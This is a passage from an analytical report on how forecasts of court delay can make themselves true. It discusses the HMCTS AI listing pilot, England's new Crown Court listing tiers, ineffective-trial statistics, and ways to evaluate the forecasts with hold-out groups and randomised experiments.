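
After the surge, Florida claims that ended in a payment settled sooner, and claims that ended without one took longer. The monthly or quarterly chance of settling changed by only a few per cent.

The finding on paid claims is the stronger of the two because the California and Michigan records cover only claims that ended in a payment, which leaves no comparison group for Florida's unpaid claims. Honryo and colleagues also measured the rise in caseload but not the wait for a trial, so they infer that the extra cases caused delay.

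They explain the pattern with a model in which a patient can drop the claim at any point and a doctor can pay at any point. Only the doctor knows whether there was negligence. Delay makes continuing less attractive to patients, so they will persist only if negligent doctors become more likely to pay in each period. Delay also makes holding out more attractive to a negligent doctor, unless patients become less likely to give up. In the model's equilibrium, both adjustments happen, so payments come sooner and patients with weak claims take longer to drop them.

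In the model, delay harms patients and doctors who did nothing wrong, the latter because the claims against them last longer. Negligent doctors are no worse off. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, including a fixed payment that the two sides can't bargain over. If a patient who was short of money could accept a smaller payment, a negligent doctor might gain from delay.

Zhou's Texas data contain only paid claims, the kind that settled sooner in Florida. About 44 per cent of the Florida claims ended without payment, and those took longer. A court that relied on the Texas results might expect a long forecast to clear cases from its list, but many of those cases could take longer.

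### Who gets a forecast that corrects itself?

A published average wait should partly correct itself, as in the worked example, if many people can still choose whether to join the queue. A long forecast will discourage some of them, and a short one will attract more. Spurr's finding on filings supports this, although those claimants were responding to a faster court, not a forecast. The correction will probably be slow enough to overshoot if the court publishes each new figure without averaging.

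The effect on people already in the queue is less certain. Those with a strong claim may get an earlier offer, if the Texas and Florida results apply to them. A person wrongly accused of negligence may wait longer for the claimant to give up. A forecast for one case could also affect that case differently from the queue as a whole. If a defendant learns that the trial is two years away and stops negotiating, the forecast helps to slow that case, even while the court's published average persuades other people not to sue.

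Correction is likely to be weaker in courts where people have few alternatives. A parent who needs a custody order usually can't get an enforceable one elsewhere without the other parent's agreement, so a forecast of a long wait may change little except how that parent plans.

A forecast of a long wait can shorten the queue by discouraging people from joining it, but some of those people may have sound claims. In the call centre research, less patient callers reacted more strongly to the announcement. In a court, the people least able to wait may be those who need the money for rent or medical treatment. With the original 100-case capacity in the worked example, a forecast of 73 days is accurate and the queue is stable, but the wait deters ten people a year who would otherwise have sued. The court has no record of them, so it would need another source, for example by asking legal advice centres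 how many clients decided not to sue because of the wait.

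## How could listing forecasts reshape trials in the Crown Court?

Few people can choose whether their criminal case joins the Crown Court's queue, so a forecast of a long wait probably does less to shorten that queue than it would in a civil court. Forecasts can still affect cases already in the queue, through the date the court sets, the number of days it reserves and what people do while they wait. Judges, lawyers and listing officers have always made such forecasts, and in early 2026 the government began testing software that makes them too.

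### The tool in Preston and Isleworth

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, is piloting the tool at Preston Crown Court in north-west England and Isleworth Crown Court in west London. Ministers say it draws on technology used in the health service. The Ministry of Justice's project page *AI Scheduling & Resource Management* describes software that helps hospitals schedule surgical teams and can rebuild a schedule when someone cancels.

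Official accounts differ on what the tool predicts. Ministers said when they announced the pilots in February that it would show how long cases were likely to take. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, told a conference that courtroom data could also help predict which trials will run over or under their planned length and which may be ineffective, the Law Gazette reported. She said that in the longer term, new tools might identify cases that deserve priority. In June, the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* said judges were "planning to use" a tool that finds cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings together. These could be functions of one tool or of several.

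The intended users have also changed, from listing officers in February to judges in June. The *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), which the Judiciary of England and Wales published on 17 July, includes both groups. It describes as "ongoing" the work of exploring how AI could help judges, supported by listing officers, make listing decisions. None of these accounts gives the tool's inputs, method or error rate. The loops described below are therefore inferences from how courts list trials, and nobody has observed them in the pilots.

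The software would add to the forecasts that listing officers already get through conversation. In its *CBA Response to Consultation on Criminal Courts Listing* (2025), the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, praised the contact between listing officers and barristers' clerks in many parts of the country. A clerk who mentions that a defendant will probably plead guilty gives the court a forecast that may not be in any database.

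### The rules since October 2026

The National Listing Framework took effect on 1 October 2026 through the judiciary's *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026). Before then, each court had its own habits and vocabulary. "Floater" and "backer", for example, both described a trial without a firm slot, but their exact meanings could vary between courts. The practice direction bans both words.

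Under the framework, judges prioritise cases by the "human impact of delay". They consider how serious the offence is, whether the defendant is in custody, whether anyone involved is a child or vulnerable, and whether delay would harm someone's wellbeing or the evidence. At the plea and trial preparation hearing, the first substantive hearing in the Crown Court, the judge puts the case into one of seven tiers.

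| Tier | Cases | Usual listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or in which delay would have an exceptional impact because someone is highly vulnerable | Fixed Date |
| 2 | Cases that depend on the memory of ordinary witnesses, in which delay would seriously threaten the evidence or someone's ability to take part, or that should last more than five days, among others | Fixed Date |
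| 3 | Other cases with ordinary witnesses | Flexible Date |
| 4 | Cases that rest mainly on police or documentary evidence, or otherwise suit a shorter trial | Flexible Date |
| 5 to 7 | Cases for High Court judges, terrorism cases and economic crime cases | Fixed Date |

A court gives a trial a Fixed Date when it is highly confident that a judge and courtroom will be available that day. A Flexible Date requires only a reasonable expectation that the court can fit the trial in. The trial may wait behind another one, in which case the court expects it to start within a day or two, and at the latest in the same week. Alternatively, the court may call the trial at any time in a period of up to a week. Judges can depart from the usual listing type in the interests of justice, for example if a Flexible Date would let the trial start much earlier.

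These rules leave the main decisions to judges but rely on forecasts throughout. To choose a tier, a judge needs an estimate of the trial's length and a view of how delay would affect the witnesses. A court can list a trial only if it is ready or the court expects it to be ready in time.

### When a trial expected to fail gets a weak slot

A court that doubts a trial will go ahead may list it behind another trial, and so cause the failure it expected.

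Courts have good reason to double-book, because many trials do not go ahead as planned. *Productivity in the Crown Court* (Domínguez, Tomlinson and Zaranko, 2025), a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found that about 15 per cent of Crown Court trials were ineffective in the years before the pandemic. The rate reached 36 per cent in 2022, when defence barristers went on strike, and fell to 25 per cent by 2024. It was still 25 per cent between April and June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). Another 31 per cent of trials in those months were "cracked", meaning that the court no longer needed to hold them, for instance because the defendant pleaded guilty at the last minute. The remaining 44 per cent started as planned.

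Roughly half of all listed trials are ready to start on the day, counting the ineffective trials that were ready but lost their slot to another case. A courtroom with one trial booked would be idle half the time. With two trials booked, and each equally likely to be ready, it would be idle a quarter of the time, but in another quarter both would be ready and the court would have to turn one away.

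Good forecasts could improve on this. Suppose a tool correctly gives one trial an 80 per cent chance of being ready and another a 20 per cent chance, and the court lists the likelier one first. The courtroom is then idle 16 per cent of the time, and the court turns away a ready trial equally often.

But suppose the tool is too pessimistic about the second trial, which really has a 50 per cent chance of being ready. The court reaches it only when the first falls through, so it goes ahead just 10 per cent of the time. Another 40 per cent of the time, it is ready but not reached. Someone who checked only whether it went ahead would wrongly conclude that the forecast was too optimistic.

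The official reasons for ineffective trials show how often this could happen. The figures below combine some of the categories that Domínguez and colleagues list.

| Reason the trial was ineffective | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-listing, or another trial overran | 947 | 1,881 |
| An advocate was absent or busy in another trial | 71 | 1,135 |
| Prosecution or defence not ready | 642 | 1,375 |
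| Defendant absent, unfit or not brought from prison | 957 | 1,590 |
| Other | 1,305 | 1,841 |
| Total | 3,922 | 7,822 |

A weak slot most directly causes the failures in the top row, which made up 24 per cent of ineffective trials in 2024 and about 6 per cent of all trials. Senior officials said the increase occurred because they had "run the system much hotter". The figures do not show that anyone had expected those particular trials to fail. Some may have lost their slot because another trial in the same courtroom overran.

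A case with a weak slot might also lose its barrister, who may accept other work if the trial has no firm date. CaseMine's commentary *R v PBN & Ors* reports that the Court of Appeal warned in November 2025 that two-week "warned lists", which leave the exact trial date open, are dangerous, especially when advocates are scarce. That case took almost six years to get from the incident to its first effective trial listing. The number of trials lost because an advocate was absent or busy rose sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but the shortage of barristers could explain much of that rise whatever kind of slot the trials had. Even if weak slots had caused every failure in the top two rows, they would account for only 39 per cent of ineffective trials.

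The new rules should make a trial less likely to fail this way more than once. A court that runs out of time for a trial can't just give it another date administratively. It must bring the case before a judge, who has to consider giving it higher priority or a Fixed Date. If the court doesn't reach a Flexible Date trial within its period, the trial should get a Fixed Date next time if practicable. The new date may still be months away.

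Courts also have a chance to prove a pessimistic forecast wrong. In the third week before a trial, court staff must meet prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses to review whether the trial is likely to go ahead. If the tool identified a missing interpreter or an unserved report by then, they might still have time to fix the problem.

A forecast that a trial will end in a guilty plea could lead the court to give it an earlier date rather than a weak slot, and the earlier date might prompt the plea. Resident Judges can set aside time for Short Trial Courts, which hear cases with a realistic prospect of resolving without a full trial, and these cases can be listed ahead of their tier. A tool that grouped cracked and ineffective trials together as "unlikely to go ahead" would not distinguish cases that may deserve an early slot from cases where someone needs to chase a witness.

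Domínguez and colleagues regard ineffective trials as more a symptom of declining productivity than a cause. Even assuming that every ineffective trial would otherwise have completed a case in the same period, they found that the increase in ineffective trials had only a modest effect on the completion rate outside the 2022 strike. If forecasts do make some trials ineffective, most of the harm would probably fall on the witnesses, victims and defendants who came to court for nothing, and the effect on the backlog would be small.

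### When a long estimate fills the time it reserves

A tool might instead forecast eight days for a trial that needs six. The court reserves eight, and the lawyers and judge, under less pressure, use them all. The next model is then trained on records in which trials of this kind take eight days. Direct evidence that this happens in Crown Court trials is lacking.

Estimates certainly have some influence on how trials run, because the practice direction requires lawyers to manage a case so that it finishes within its estimate or the court's timetable. A four-day forecast could therefore be as self-fulfilling as an eight-day one, if lawyers shortened their questioning to meet it. No one could tell from the trial's length whether they had cut repetition or something important.

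A long estimate can also get a trial a better slot. Under the new tiers, a case estimated to last more than five days goes into Tier 2 and normally gets a Fixed Date. A fraud case based on bank records would otherwise probably go into Tier 4, with a Flexible Date. If its lawyers want a firm date, they have a reason to estimate six days instead of five, and the court will then reserve six. The incentive is limited to cases near the boundary, because any case that depends on the memory of ordinary witnesses is in Tier 2 regardless of its length.

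The judiciary's *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026) advises judges to test estimates of trial length with the parties where appropriate, and not to round them to fit the diary. An independent forecast from the AI tool could help judges resist inflated estimates. But if the tool was trained on trials that had filled generous bookings, it would tend to confirm further generous estimates.

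Domínguez and colleagues found that national average hearing times for each offence group were relatively stable outside the pandemic. This is some evidence against trials commonly expanding to fill longer bookings, which should have raised those averages. In late 2024 the averages were 8.5 hours for sexual offences, 3.5 for violence and 3.1 for all cases. They include cases that ended in a guilty plea, so a change confined to contested trials could be hard to detect.

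The hearing time courts fitted into a day did change, averaging 3.9 hours per sitting day in 2019–20, 2.9 in 2022–23 and 3.3 in 2024–25. At the 2019–20 rate, 18 hours of evidence and argument would take 4.6 days. At the 2024–25 rate, they would take 5.5 days, which would move the case from a five-day booking to a six-day one and so into Tier 2. Actual trials probably get more hearing time per day than these averages, which include days when trials did not go ahead. A model trained only on the number of days would treat the court's slower pace as a feature of the case. Forecasting hearing hours separately from days would avoid this, much as separating work from waiting would in the Italian courts.

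Underestimating a trial's length harms other cases. If a trial booked for five days takes seven, the next trial in that courtroom may lose its slot, and the court records the failure against the next trial. An office that studied each case separately would find one long trial and one ineffective trial, but miss the bad estimate that linked them. The Lady Chief Justice hopes to predict overruns, which would address this problem. If the tool forecast an overrun and the court booked two more days, the forecast would be useful because it prevented the overrun it predicted.

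### When a distant date changes pleas and witnesses

In 2025 a London Crown Court offered a case a trial date in October 2029, the Law Gazette reported. That wait was exceptional, as the median time from charge to completion in the Crown Court was 181 days in the last three months of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly*. But if a forecast leads a court to set a late trial date, the delay could change the evidence and the defendant's choices before the trial begins.

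Some people argue that defendants exploit delay by refusing to plead guilty in the hope that witnesses will forget or give up. A less cynical explanation is that people put off a painful decision when nothing forces them to make it. If a forecast of a long case delays the trial, either behaviour would make a long case more likely, because a contested case needs more court time than a guilty plea. The effect should be weaker for defendants in prison awaiting trial, who have more reason to want the case over than those on bail.

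The available figures are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. Using official court statistics, Domínguez and colleagues put the average guilty plea rate at 65 per cent across all offences. They found that the average number of hearings before a guilty plea rose from 1.9 in 2019 to 2.3 in 2024, while the backlog roughly doubled. They suggest that longer waits may be part of the reason, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies says only that this "could" be making cases harder to process.

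A change in the mix of cases could produce some of the same pattern. Sexual and violent offences rose from 26 per cent of completed cases in 2019 to 36 per cent in 2024. People accused of them plead guilty less often, with rates for sexual offences between 18 and 39 per cent. As an illustration, if 40 per cent of defendants in sexual and violent cases pleaded guilty and 70 per cent in all others, the change in mix alone would lower the overall rate from about 62 to 59 per cent. The new mix could also increase the average number of hearings before a plea, if sexual and violent cases need more preparation.

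Lawyers also affect when defendants plead. A defendant who can't get proper advice until shortly before the trial may plead late without meaning to exploit the delay. The rise in absent and double-booked advocates suggests that this has become a bigger problem, and the Legal Aid Agency's day-to-day budget fell by 28.7 per cent in real terms between 2007–08 and 2023–24. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, proposed piloting a later plea hearing so that the two sides could talk properly first. The Judiciary of England and Wales replied that it had seen no reliable evidence that this would produce more guilty pleas, and that existing timescales are long enough if the parties do what the rules already require. That reply concerns the date of the plea hearing, not the trial, but it suggests that preparation matters as well as the length of the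 wait.

The way courts record cases creates another difficulty, because a count of hearings doesn't measure months. The count can rise when courts hold more administrative hearings or when trials keep falling through. If a defendant always meant to plead guilty on the day of the trial and the court postpones it once, the plea comes one hearing later even though the defendant's intentions haven't changed.

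If many more defendants were holding out until the day of the trial to see whether the witnesses turned up, more trials should have cracked because of last-minute guilty pleas. But cracked trials fell from 34 per cent of all trials in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2024. A fairer comparison leaves out ineffective trials, which had become more common, and on that basis the share barely changed, from about 40 per cent to 41 per cent. This suggests there was no large rise in brinkmanship. There could still have been a smaller one, because trials also crack when the prosecution drops the case, and a fall in dropped cases could have hidden a rise in late pleas.

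There is less evidence about witnesses. The breakdown of ineffective trials doesn't list absent witnesses separately, so they presumably come under "Other", which grew by 41 per cent while the total doubled. That doesn't suggest a surge in witnesses failing to appear on the day. But if a witness withdraws a year before the trial, the case may end altogether and so never be counted as an ineffective trial.

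On this evidence, longer waits may delay some guilty pleas, but the national figures can't show how many. The figures also cover the whole wait, which has many causes, and don't separate out any delay that a forecast adds.

Two rules in the framework work against this loop. A serious risk that delay will damage the evidence puts a case in Tier 2, and a delay beyond what the judge expected at the plea hearing is a further reason for priority. A forecast that witnesses are likely to drop out should therefore bring the trial forward and help prevent the loss it predicts. But if most contested cases depend on the memory of ordinary witnesses, most will be in Tier 2, and courts can't move them all to the front. A higher tier also doesn't automatically entitle a case to displace a trial that already has a date.

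### Caseload forecasts and the number of sitting days

Forecasts also affect the whole Crown Court by influencing its number of sitting days. A sitting day is a day on which a judge hears cases in one courtroom, and governments have used it as the basic unit for court budgets. Domínguez and colleagues report that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, sets the number each year using forecasts that the Ministry of Justice makes with prosecutors, the Home Office and the police.

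Unlike the loops above, this one tends to push the outcome away from the forecast. If the ministry expects a large backlog and pays for more sitting days, the backlog should turn out smaller than expected. If the ministry expects too small a backlog and pays for fewer days, the error should grow. Suppose a forecast is 5,000 cases too low, and the ministry therefore funds 2,000 fewer days than it otherwise would have. Courts finished about 1.05 cases per sitting day in the last nine months of 2024. At that rate, they would finish 2,100 fewer cases, and the forecast would be 7,100 cases too low instead of 5,000.

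The Ministry of Justice's September 2023 projection of 64,000 open cases for March 2025 was 12,957 too low. Clearing those extra cases would have taken roughly 12,300 sitting days at the 2024 rate. The projection could have caused part of this error, if a higher one would have led the government to fund more sitting days. There is no direct evidence of this, and a small change in how quickly the courts finished cases could explain most of the gap. Across 100,000 sitting days, finishing 0.1 fewer cases per day would leave 10,000 more cases open.

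The number of cases the Crown Court finished per sitting day fell from 1.16 in 2019–20 to 0.90 in 2022–23. Between 2019 and 2024, sitting days rose by 29 per cent but completed cases rose by only 17 per cent. Domínguez and colleagues estimate that if courts had kept up their 2019–20 rate, they would have finished 78,000 more cases between 2021 and 2024. The growing share of complex cases explains only about a third of that shortfall. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of new cases and sitting days could therefore still have been far wrong about the backlog.

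The government has since weakened the link between forecasts and sitting days by removing the financial cap on Crown Court sittings for 2026–27. A low forecast can no longer reduce the number of days the courts can afford that year. Sittings are now limited mainly by the numbers of judges, barristers and courtrooms. Forecasts still influence decisions about those numbers, but the effects take years to appear.

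Projections of the Crown Court backlog also include expected gains from better listing. On a web page from before the government dropped judge-only trials, the Ministry of Justice projected that the backlog could pass 200,000 by 2035 without action, or reach 174,000 with investment alone. With investment, court reform and greater efficiency, it would be 118,000 lower than without action. For that last projection, the ministry assumed efficiency gains of about 5 per cent by 2028–29 and 10 per cent by 2030–31, and it included an "AI Listing Assistant" among its efficiency measures. If the ministry recruited fewer judges because it expected those gains, and they didn't arrive, the forecast would have added to the backlog.

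The Crown Court backlog rose from 74,016 cases at the end of 2024 to 80,098 a year later, according to the Ministry of Justice's *JiN Summary Tables* (2026). It fell slightly in the first three months of 2026, the first quarterly fall since 2023 (Criminal Bar Association, *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise*, 2026). By October, Scottish Legal News put it at almost 81,000, so the fall seems not to have lasted. The Justice Secretary predicted that backlogs would start falling during this Parliament even without judge-only trials (Lithgow, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*, 2026).

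### What the pilot's criteria could reveal

The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament in March 2026 that HMCTS would judge the listing pilot by criteria including four expected effects, and would also consider feedback from staff and judges (Sackman, 2026, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*). The table shows whether each effect could reveal the three loops in individual cases.

| Criterion | Weak slot | Long booking | Distant date |
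|---|---|---|---|
| Less administrative effort | No | No | No |
| More timely and consistent listing | No | No | The wait at most, not its effect on pleas |
| Listing accuracy and repeated work | Yes, if the court counts ready trials that it didn't reach | Overruns, but not padding | No |
| Effective use of court capacity | No, because another trial fills the courtroom | Only if the court measures hours of hearing time as well as days | No |
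| Feedback from staff and judges | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |

Accuracy is the measure most likely to mislead, because a forecast counts as correct even if it helped cause the outcome. This can happen when a trial fails after the tool predicted failure, or when a trial fills an unnecessarily long booking. It is more useful to count how often trials lose their slots and have to return to a judge for a new date. HMCTS could find weak slots by comparing that count with the tool's forecasts.

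The ineffective trial rate could also fall without any trial happening sooner. If a tool warns that a trial will probably fail, the court can take it out of the list before the day, and it then counts as "vacated" instead of ineffective. Witnesses avoid a wasted journey but still have to wait for a new date. An evaluation would therefore need to count both vacated and ineffective trials. Courts already vacate trials often. The number of vacated Crown Court trials passed 6,000 in a single quarter for the first time in early 2026, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*. By comparison, there were 7,822 ineffective trials in the whole of 2024.

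None of the criteria covers guilty pleas or witnesses who withdraw, and the feedback would come from people who work in the courts, not from those waiting for a trial. The pilot could therefore meet every stated criterion even if distant trial dates were changing how cases ended. But the minister's list was not exhaustive, and HMCTS might add measures of pleas and withdrawals. She said that if the project went ahead, HMCTS would design an evaluation that met the government's standards for social research and would expect to publish it.

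That evaluation would also depend on what courts record now. Under the judiciary's *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), courts should be able to identify each case's tier, type of date, estimated length and outcome, and the reason for any ineffective trial. HMCTS could use those records to check whether Flexible Date trials fail more often than similar Fixed Date ones. But the records listed in the guidance don't include what an AI tool predicted or whether the prediction affected the slot. Unless the pilot courts keep that information separately, nobody will be able to tell which of the failed trials had been moved because of a forecast.

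## How can an office tell that its forecasts are making themselves true?

To tell whether its forecasts are making themselves true, an office needs to know what would have happened to similar cases without a forecast. Counting how many recorded forecasts came true is not enough, because the count may include forecasts that helped to cause their own outcomes.

### How a worthless forecast becomes 70 per cent accurate

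Suppose an office has 1,000 identical cases, each with a 50 per cent chance of closing within six months. A model labels 500 of them "fast" and 500 "slow" at random. If staff ignore the labels, half of the fast cases close and half of the slow ones stay open, so the labels are right 50 per cent of the time.

Now suppose staff move time from the slow cases to the fast ones. The closing rate rises to 70 per cent for fast cases and drops to 30 per cent for slow ones. The labels are correct for the 350 fast cases that close and the 350 slow cases that stay open, so their accuracy is 70 per cent. But the office still closes 500 cases in total, 350 fast and 150 slow.

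Other ways of using the same labels give different results:

| What staff do | Fast cases closed | Slow cases closed | Total closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 250 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| Move time from slow cases to fast ones | 350 | 150 | 500 | 70% |
| Move time, and the slow cases lose more than the fast ones gain | 350 | 50 | 400 | 80% |
| Give spare time to the fast cases | 350 | 250 | 600 | 60% |
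| Give spare time to the slow cases | 250 | 350 | 600 | 40% |

The labels are most accurate when the office closes the fewest cases. In the last row they are less accurate than a coin toss, yet the office closes 100 more cases than it would have by ignoring them. A manager who looked only at accuracy would keep the practice in the third row and drop the one in the fifth.

### When a model scores better and patients do worse

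Doctors face a similar problem when they use predicted survival to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

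To see what happens to the model's score, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80.

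Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their formal result for a deliberately simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The model divides patients into two groups using one feature that doctors had ignored, and doctors then treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. A model counts as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They prove that this always happens if treatment doesn't lower the chance of the outcome in either group, regardless of how well the model predicted the old data. The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it or treats a group that treatment harms, and a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling.

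This result also holds if we replace radiotherapy with staff time and survival with closing a case. If staff time helps every kind of case, giving it only to the cases most likely to close will never lower the AUC. The AUC can rise because staff who used to work on every case now neglect the slow ones, which is harmful, or because staff who used to work on none now help the fast ones, which is useful. An office therefore can't tell from the AUC alone whether the change was harmful or useful.

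In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. Some increased the AUC by more than 0.1.

They also proved that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference. In the 1,000-case example, a forecast of 50 per cent for every case matches the old records, while forecasts of 70 and 30 per cent match the results after staff have moved their time. No set of forecasts matches both. A tool that stays perfectly calibrated in use may therefore be having no effect. A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but the cause could be a new law or a shortage of judges rather than the tool.

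Few offices treat all their cases alike before they adopt a model, and the medical setting has no queue in which helping one patient delays another. A court therefore can't use the proofs to determine whether its own tool is harmful. But they show that the court should monitor what staff do and what happens to cases, as well as how accurate the forecasts are. Comparing results from before and after the court adopts the tool is a start, but other policies may change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen care-givers and withhold it from others, then compare how their patients fare.

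### Displacement inside an experiment

Assigning labels at random can show how a label affects a case, but not whether labelling helps the office overall. In the 1,000-case example the labels were already random, so the office had in effect run an experiment. Of the 500 cases labelled fast and prioritised, 70 per cent closed, compared with 30 per cent of the 500 labelled slow and neglected. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap in groups of that size. The gap correctly measures how much better it is for a case to be labelled fast than slow. But the office closed no more cases in total, because each extra closure among the fast cases meant one fewer among the slow ones.

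This is displacement. The usual analysis of an experiment misses it because it assumes that treating one case does not affect another, which is reasonable in a trial of a pill but false when cases compete for the same staff.

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment that measured whether a public service for young, educated job seekers reduced other job seekers' chances of finding work. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets at none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all, then randomly chose who would get it. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help, especially in weak labour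 markets. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

An office with several teams could use the same design, with some teams prioritising half their cases and others none. If 30 per cent of unprioritised cases closed in the teams that set priorities and 50 per cent in the teams that didn't, prioritising some cases would have lowered the closure rate for the rest by 20 percentage points.

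Displacement can account for much of an apparent effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compares two ways of testing prices on Airbnb, where guests can switch from one listing to another. About a third of the effect found by randomising individual listings disappeared when the experiment randomised clusters of listings instead. A court cannot use that figure to estimate its own error, but the cause is similar.

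Limited staff can also make a small trial a poor guide to a large programme. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024), people in a trial may have to wait for one another when the service has limited capacity. Enrolling more people without adding staff can even make the trial less likely to detect an effect. A tool that speeds up 50 cases in a pilot may do much less for 5,000 if the same number of staff handle them.

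An office can avoid much of this problem by randomising periods of time instead of individual cases. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) discusses switchback experiments, which alternately turn a change on and off for the whole system. A court could use its forecasts to schedule some randomly chosen weeks and not others, then compare how many trials went ahead and how long courtrooms stood empty. This method is less good at measuring effects on the length of a case, because a case that lasts fourteen months spans both kinds of week. A trial that loses its slot in one week also returns in a later one. Li and colleagues found that, in a model of a congested queue, the standard analysis of switchbacks wastes information, and that methods based on the queue itself can be materially more accurate.

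Randomising teams keeps each case under one system, provided the teams don't share staff, courtrooms or lawyers. Randomising whole courts separates the groups better, but there are far fewer courts than cases. Suppose 20 courts handle 500 cases each, and 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes is due to differences between courts. By a standard formula, the 10,000 cases then provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. Comparing each court with its own earlier results can recover some of the lost information.

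The planned trial in Zacatecas would randomise files handled by the same staff, so the prosecutor's office could learn whether listed files do better than unlisted ones. The office would have to randomise weeks or teams to learn whether it closes more files overall.

### Hiding the forecast from some decision-makers

A hold-out group is a random selection of cases, or of whole offices, handled without the forecast. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such groups mainly as a source of retraining data that the forecast hasn't affected. Its example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, a model refitted to all the records will underestimate their risk, as it could for the women at risk of violence in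 Zacatecas.

To prevent this, the hospital would leave some randomly chosen women without a score, treat them according to ordinary best practice, and fit the next model only to them. It couldn't instead use women who had a score but didn't get aspirin, because doctors didn't choose them at random.

Retraining until the model stops changing isn't a good substitute. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. The score could settle at 30 per cent, because doctors would respond with a milder treatment than the patient needs, which would keep the risk at 30 per cent, as forecast.

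People in the hold-out group lose whatever benefit the forecast brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no such group can be less ethical, because everyone then gets scores that grow less accurate. Under their assumptions, the total loss from the best hold-out policy grows with the population to the power of two thirds. With eight times as many patients, the total loss is about four times as large, so the loss per patient halves. They assume that an accurate score helps patients. If nobody yet knows whether a court's forecasts help, it is also unclear whether people in the hold-out group lose anything.

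To detect self-fulfilment, an office should still calculate forecasts for the hold-out group but keep them hidden from staff. It can then compare outcomes in cases where staff saw a given forecast with outcomes in cases where the same forecast was hidden. In the 1,000-case example, the labels would be 50 per cent accurate when hidden and 70 per cent accurate when shown. The office itself created the extra 20 points of accuracy. A separate team or office should handle the hold-out cases, because staff who also handle prioritised cases may have less time for them.

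Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, hid forecasts in roughly this way. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the case numbers, because a court employee assigned them in sequence.

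Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. When judges saw the scores, they released 705 of 948 people on a signed promise, and when they didn't, they released 705 of 943. That suggested the scores had little overall effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the complete data, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and shows that the scores did change some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent could leave on a signed promise when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't.

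These changes had no detectable effect on what people did next. New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with visible scores and 27 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail may have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If 13 more people in every 100 had to pay bail, and 5 per cent of those 13 changed their behaviour, fewer than one person in 100 would act differently. On this rough calculation, a forecast can influence a judge's decisions and barely change the outcome it predicts.

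The experiment may have underestimated how much the scores influence judges, because a judge who sees them in half the cases may learn what they depend on and use that knowledge in the other half. The result is also weak evidence about scheduling, because a late trial date lengthens a case far more directly than bail deters a crime.

### Comparisons that need no hidden forecasts

An agency that plans to give a tool to every court can introduce it in stages and compare the earlier courts with the later ones. Kondylis and Stein did this with the deadlines in Dakar. The method assumes that the courts would have followed similar trends without the change, and that a change in one court doesn't affect the others. Choosing the order at random makes the first assumption safer. If the courts with the worst delays go first, some may improve only because they had been through an unusually bad period.

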